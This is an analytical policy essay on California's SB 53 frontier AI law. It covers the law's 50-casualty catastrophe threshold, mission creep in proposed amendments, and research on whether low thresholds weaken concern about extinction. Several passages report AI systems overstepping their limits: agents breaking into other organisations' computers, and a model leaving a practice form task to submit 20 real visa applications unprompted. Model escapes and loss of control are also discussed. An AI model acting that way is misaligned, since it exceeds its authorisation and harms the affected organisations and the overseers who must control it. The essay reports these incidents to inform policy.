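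Anyone who judged the bill by its casualty figure would therefore have wrongly concluded that it had become broader. The committee's September analysis lists the ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, but doesn't mention the lower figure among the changes or give a reason for it.

The other numbers haven't fallen steadily either. SB 1047 set its property threshold at $500 million, and SB 53 raised it to $1 billion. New York lowered its casualty figure from 100 to 50 to match California, but Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act kept it at 50.

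### Creep, or a purpose catching up

In 2026, advocates sought to relax the requirement of harm. CalMatters reported in September that they wanted a lower threshold that would cover incidents like the recent hackings. Those hackings injured nobody, so the advocates were asking for reports of events without casualties. Newsom's officials recommended wider reporting two months later.

A critic can fairly call this mission creep. In September 2025, legislators gave up independent audits, whistleblower protection for contractors and some reporting of harmless incidents, partly to satisfy the bill's opponents. Within fourteen months, state officials had recommended mandatory audits, protection for contractors and wider reporting. The incidents of 2026 can't fully explain these recommendations. In February, a month after SB 53 took effect and months before the Hugging Face breach, the law's author,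 Scott Wiener, predicted that audit provisions could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A company that had accepted SB 53 as a settled compromise might reasonably conclude that more demands would follow.

If supporters treat each compromise as a starting point for further demands, opponents have good reason to fight even mild bills. Albergotti found that AI companies were already doing this in 2025, when they opposed SB 53 as the start of a slippery slope.

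The other reading is that legislators always wanted to hear about dangerous behaviour by AI models but badly misjudged what it would look like. They wrote in the findings of SB 53 that timely reports would keep the authorities informed of emerging risks. AI agents then began to break into other organisations' computers, and GovAI points out that the public learned of this only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that were breached. On this reading, amending the law would repair its failure to achieve its declared purpose in its first year, rather than give it a new purpose.

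The best evidence for this reading comes from the Trump administration, which opposes new AI rules. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. Nobody was hurt, and the department processed none of the applications. Yet the administration's new AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it began to design a process for doing so. Newsom's officials had reached the same conclusion, so the events probably had more to do with it than a general preference for regulation.

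The visa applications also show why critics are nervous, since a state office that collects reports of badly completed forms would seem absurd. This incident was relevant to loss of control because the model left a practice exercise and acted on a real government website without anyone telling it to. Most form-filling errors don't have that relevance, so a well-written trigger would have to cover unauthorized actions like this one while excluding ordinary mistakes on forms.

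The two readings fit different proposals. Wider incident reporting looks mostly like a repair, since it serves the original purpose and the events of 2026 led some opponents, including OpenAI, to change their position. Mandatory audits are a mixture of the two, because supporters wanted them all along and the incidents gave them an opportunity. The clearest expansion is the proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. A cap would help prevent loss of control, which SB 53 already covers, but limiting how companies do research is a very different job for a state than reading their safety plans.

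### Which brakes would loosen

SB 53 has several features that limit mission creep, and the 2026 proposals would keep some of them. In a proposal from outside government, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting on a much wider range of AI systems. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. SB 53's reporting duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it may not cover such a worm.

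| Brake in SB 53 | What it keeps out | Proposals that would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed pathways | deepfakes, bias, bad medical advice | none reported, though a cap on self-improvement would add a new subject |
| Limits on compute and revenue | smaller models and companies | Matias and Zhang's wider reporting; perhaps the state's baseline standards |
| Penalty of at most $1 million per violation | ruinous fines | none reported, though a shutdown could cost far more |
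| No private suits over reporting | delay by rivals, neighbours or campaigners | none reported |
| Harm required for most reports | harmless escapes and thefts | the state's wider incident reporting |

It is unclear which companies the baseline standards would cover. The governor's announcement says that "all AI companies" would have to follow them, but UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. If the announcement is literally right, a start-up with six employees could be subject to rules written for companies like OpenAI.

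SB 53 will also cover more developers without any amendment as more of them pass the compute limit of 10^26 operations. The committee's September analysis cites projections that some models would use about 100 times as much computing power in 2026 as models did in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. The revenue limit would still spare smaller companies most of the planning duties, and the state's annual review could recommend a higher compute limit.

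Judging by CEQA, the ban on private suits deserves the most protection. CEQA caused so much delay largely because almost any determined opponent could sue under it. A wider reporting duty that only the attorney general enforces could be annoying and expensive, but a company's rivals would find it hard to exploit.

### Too much attention to ordinary accidents

People who care mainly about extinction have almost the opposite worry. A law with a 50-casualty threshold may expand toward preventing casualties in general, leaving competent regulators to spend their time on accidents that could never threaten humanity.

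Suppose that an office can investigate 40 incidents a year, and receives reports of 60 that injured someone and 60 escapes that injured nobody. If it ranks them by the number of people hurt, it will never investigate an escape. This can happen without any official deliberately neglecting the risk of extinction, because injured people have families and lawyers who demand answers, and journalists will ask why the office ignored a death to study the logs of an escape that hurt nobody.

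Widening the law to cover smaller models would increase the pressure. Matias and Zhang report that developers had released hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. If one in a thousand caused a reportable incident each year, the office would receive hundreds of extra reports, most of them about ordinary software failures. Staff would have to sort through these to find any report of the adaptive worm.

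For this reason, someone worried about extinction has as much reason as Cowen or Ball to keep the list of pathways short. The two sides would disagree about requiring that an incident cause harm, which spares companies paperwork but hides the escapes that matter most for extinction. Legislators could drop that requirement and keep the list. They could also reserve part of the office's staff for incidents that hurt nobody, so that a bad year for ordinary accidents would not occupy the whole staff.

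## Whether a low figure cheapens the word catastrophe

If a law treats 51 injuries as a catastrophe, people who hear a scientist warn that AI could cause a catastrophe may picture something like a bad train crash. They might then take warnings of extinction less seriously, or group extinction with accidents. That would undermine the goal of the strategic argument for a low figure, which is to help prevent existential catastrophe.

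A low figure could weaken the word "catastrophe" only in three steps. People would have to learn how the law uses the word, most likely from the news. That would have to make them picture a smaller event when they hear it. And picturing a smaller event would have to make them less worried about extinction, or less willing to do anything about it.

No one prominent seems to make this objection, but people who worry about AI have informally debated a similar one. In one online exchange, a participant preferred to talk about avoiding "catastrophe" because it sounds more plausible than "extinction" and doesn't require winning an argument about whether everyone would die. The same participant admitted that listeners may not feel how large the danger is. Someone else thought the word hid the real subject, since a bank's loss of $500 million is also a catastrophe. The reply was that an AI unable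 to do that much damage probably couldn't pose an existential threat either. That is a sensible reason to watch for smaller disasters, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the word.

### Lower bars in insurance and engineering

The word "catastrophe" already covered events short of the end of the world when California's legislators adopted it. Insurers and engineers had official definitions long before, and their thresholds are lower than California's.

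| Where the word applies | What is enough for a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| American property insurance (Property Claim Services, which numbers catastrophes for the industry) | $25 million of insured property losses, if the event affects many policyholders and insurers |
| Large airliners (Federal Aviation Administration rule) | a failure that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft |
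| American military equipment (the safety standard MIL-STD-882E) | one death, one permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million |
| Frontier AI (SB 53) | more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage |

Insurers can call a hailstorm that ruins a few thousand roofs a catastrophe, and military engineers can call a faulty brake one if it might kill a single soldier. Probably almost no one worries less about nuclear war because of these older usages, but that may be only because they have stayed within their fields. Most people never read an insurance bulletin or a military standard, whereas newspapers discuss SB 53 and human extinction in the same article.

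Engineers also use the word in a way that partly supports the objection. In MIL-STD-882E, "catastrophic" is the highest of four severity categories, above "critical", "marginal" and "negligible". It is the top category in aviation too, and means roughly the worst outcome the machine could cause. By that standard, the catastrophic category for AI should begin somewhere near extinction, and 51 injuries belong one or two categories lower.

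Engineers, however, readily put very different events in their top category. One death and a thousand deaths are both catastrophic under the military standard. In aviation, no single fault may be able to cause a catastrophic failure, and such a failure must be extremely improbable, which the regulator's guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Since a handful of deaths already justifies nearly the strictest rule engineers can meet, they would gain little by dividing the category. SB 53 requires much less, mainly a published plan that the company designs itself. That may be enough for a risk of 50 casualties, but it would satisfy few people who believed in a real risk of extinction. The bigger problem with a single category may therefore be that it attaches the same mild duty to both risks.

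### When a word for harm widens

The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of words for harm. Haslam (2016) traced how the concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice had each come to cover new kinds of event as well as milder ones. *Harm inflation* (Haslam, Dakin and colleagues, 2020) reviews the later research. Psychologists call the spread to milder cases vertical creep. Calling an event with 50 casualties a catastrophe would be vertical creep to anyone who had kept the word for something much larger.

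The experiments closest to the objection are in *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023). Across five studies, 1,819 Americans learned about workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment through only borderline examples, only severe examples, or a mixture. In all five, people who saw borderline examples thought the harm less serious than people who saw severe ones.

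This supports the second step of the objection, that a wider meaning changes what people picture. But the participants' response was partly reasonable, because bullying is less serious on average if the word includes mild incidents. For the objection to hold, mild examples must also lead people to underrate severe ones. Dakin and colleagues predicted that adding mild examples to severe ones would disproportionately reduce perceived seriousness, but their results did not consistently support this. That mix of mild and severe examples is the better comparison with AI, since people will keep hearing about extinction even if statutes call 50 casualties a catastrophe.

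A disaster that seriously injures 51 people is also a clear case of harm, and it would lead the news in most countries for days. The effect on "catastrophe" might therefore be weaker than the effect on "bullying", or absent.

### Whether warnings wear out

Another version of the worry is that people who repeatedly hear about catastrophic risks will stop listening if no catastrophe follows. The best evidence for this comes from tornado warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, comparing areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. They found that where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.

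Those effects on deaths are large, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the analysis missed. Later research on tornado warnings has had mixed results. In one study, a county's actual false-alarm rate predicted how people responded to warnings but not how high they thought the rate was. If people responded differently because they noticed false alarms and lost trust, we would expect the actual rate to predict both.

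LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, looked for the effect in a laboratory. Students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night cost $5,000. Most of the students got advice from a computer, and LeClerc varied how cautious the advice was. He analysed the results of 354 students, including a control group that got no advice. In the table, a compliance score of 1 means that students chose as they would have without advice.

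| Computer advised salting if the chance of freezing was at least | False alarms, as a share of advice to salt | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students followed the advice most in the two middle groups. The most cautious computer gave too many false alarms. The least cautious one missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and LeClerc suspects that these misses made the students' decisions worse. A warning system can lose influence by warning too rarely as well as too often, so a higher threshold may not always protect the value of a warning.

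Small changes in the false-alarm rate made no significant difference, but telling students the chance of freezing along with the advice raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and average compliance from 1.06 to 1.12. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, concluded that forecasters should include the probability.

A law that classes 51 injuries as a catastrophe makes no prediction, so it can't be a false alarm. False alarms are a closer comparison for the announcements that might follow, if companies and officials kept declaring catastrophic risks that came to nothing. A low figure would make such announcements more common, but also more likely to come true. People can see a warning about 50 casualties come true, whereas a warning about extinction would always look like a false alarm because no one would survive to see it come true.

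### How people already think about extinction

The objection depends on people already treating extinction as a special kind of disaster, a view that careless wording could weaken. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that most people don't see extinction this way. They asked British and American participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original comparison, thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, because only extinction destroys the whole future.

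Of the participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% of the British and 19% of the Americans agreed with Parfit. The rest seemed to focus on the people who would die, and by that measure killing 80% of people does most of the harm of killing everyone. Among other participants, who read a short text asking them to think about the long-term consequences, more agreed with Parfit: 50% in Britain and 39% in America.

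A low legal figure can't take away a distinction that most people weren't already making. But the study compares two disasters that would each kill billions, so it doesn't show that people confuse 8 billion deaths with 50. It also leaves open whether a legal label would make Parfit's distinction harder to teach.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for its prevention to become society's highest priority. One group first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million, which lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Comparison with a smaller disaster therefore made extinction seem worse instead of cheapening it.

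Yet the comparison hardly changed people's priorities. Participants also chose between reducing extinction risk and spending on current problems such as healthcare and education, on a scale from −3 to +3, where +3 strongly favoured reducing extinction risk. The average was 0.64 for the group that had thought about the city and 0.54 for the other. This difference of 0.07 standard deviations could easily be chance, though with about 500 people in each group, the experiment would usually have missed any effect below about 0.12. But if a deliberate comparison with a million deaths has so little effect on people's priorities, one word in a state law is unlikely to change them much.

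### Whether one fear crowds out another

A much larger set of experiments tested the reverse objection. Critics often say that talk about extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased algorithms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Different groups read five headlines about existential risks, about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

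In two of the experiments, the existential headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing such a disaster, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline after correction for the number of tests, and a larger experiment did not reproduce it.

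Zvi Mowshowitz's *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats this result as an example of a general rule that one worry about AI seldom displaces another. The rule would weaken the cheapening objection, but the experiments support only half of it. They show how reading about extinction affects concern about smaller harms, while the objection is about the reverse effect. The smaller harms in the study were also things like misinformation and job losses, not mass casualties.

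Some evidence suggests that people respond more to dangers that feel close. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that public concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. A law about disasters on the scale of a plane crash might hold attention better than one about human extinction. But someone who starts to worry about losing a job doesn't necessarily start to worry about extinction.

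None of these studies tested a legal definition. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show people a news story about an AI law, randomly varying whether the law uses the word "catastrophic" or "severe" and whether its figure is 50 or 10 million, and ask how seriously they take the risk of extinction. With about 1,600 people in each of the four groups, the test would probably detect a difference as small as a tenth of a standard deviation between any two groups. The total, about 6,400 people, is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

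### How the press received the figure

Journalists in 2026 mostly complained that the threshold was too high. Mother Jones wrote in October that the "threshold for danger seems very high" in Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, which borrows California's figure. It objected that the government would have no power over a model that might kill only a few people. A month earlier, CalMatters had written that SB 53 set "a high bar" for the incidents that companies must report.

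These reactions are evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that a figure of 50 makes a catastrophe sound trivial. Both outlets seem to have found 50 casualties a large number because they compared it with ordinary accidents, where even one death is serious, rather than with extinction.

But Mother Jones was asking when the government may block a model, and CalMatters was asking what a company must report, so neither was discussing the word "catastrophe". Both also wrote after a summer in which AI agents broke into other people's computers without hurting anyone, when any casualty figure would have looked too high. And a reader could agree that the threshold is too high and still think that 50 deaths is about the worst that AI might do.

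There is better evidence that journalists conflate the two scales. The same CalMatters article says that California's laws address the "potentially existential risks of AI", and in the next sentence gives a definition that starts at 50 deaths. Another article described SB 53's catastrophic risks as disasters that could plausibly threaten human civilisation, and then gave the same figure. Fitzgerald, in *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*, wrote of "catastrophic harm involving dozens of casualties" without treating the phrase as strange.

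In the first two of these articles, though, the confusion is the opposite of the one the objection predicts. Readers are likely to think that the law deals with threats to civilisation, which makes a disaster with 50 casualties seem closer to extinction in seriousness. That may help a bill to pass. It also gives people who fear overreach a fair complaint, because voters may believe they are getting protection from the end of humanity when 51 injuries would meet the legal test. People who fear extinction should be uneasy too, since the public may not ask for a stronger law if it thinks one already covers the problem.

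### A different word, or a second tier

Legislators could avoid cheapening the word "catastrophe" by giving the lower threshold another name, but they can't control which word journalists use, and most people will only see the news. California in effect tried this with the vetoed SB 1047, which used the term "critical harms". GZERO Media still ran the headline *California wants to prevent an AI “catastrophe”*, although the article itself quoted the bill's term, and The Nation (2024) said the bill was about "catastrophic harms".

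It may be easier to give the larger danger its own name. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who recalls that people worried about extinction used to say "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. The term helped make the subject respectable, but plenty of safety work has nothing to do with extinction, so Critch distinguishes "existential safety" from safety in general. A separate term like this lets insurers and engineers keep using "catastrophe" for smaller disasters. It doesn't settle every case, because specialists also lack a short word for a disaster that kills a billion people and spares the rest.

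Legislators could instead write two tiers into the law, one starting at 50 casualties and the other at, say, 10 million deaths or a permanent loss of human control. This would separate the two dangers more firmly than a change of name, but only if the tiers carried different duties. A reporting duty would be nearly useless in the upper tier, because the worst disasters would leave no survivors to make or receive a report. A planning duty would make more sense, and might require a company to explain what would stop an escaped model from doing unlimited damage and have outsiders check that explanation before the company trains its next model.

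The weakness of tiers is that companies would have a say in which one applies. Few developers would volunteer their model for the upper tier, and an official who disagreed would have to defend an estimate of something nobody can measure. The lower tier might also come to seem unimportant. A practical drawback is that tiers would break up a definition that three states now share almost word for word.

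A simpler remedy is to keep the figure and state plainly which worse outcomes the definition covers. SB 53's definition has no upper limit, so it covers a disaster that kills everyone as well as one that kills 51 people, but the law's findings never mention extinction. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares recounts advising the drafters of SB 1047 to be much more explicit that AI threatens extinction. The experiments give some support to this approach. A short text about the long-term future roughly doubled the share of people who saw extinction as uniquely bad, and students paid more attention to advice that came with a probability.

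The difficulty is political, because a legislator who thinks extinction is science fiction may still vote for a bill about bioweapons and hacking, but could be put off by a finding in it about the end of humanity. Soares argues in his essay that people are ready to hear about the danger if someone tells them bluntly, and part of his evidence is how well his book about it was received. But people who agree to read a book about AI killing everyone are probably more open to the idea than the average state legislator.
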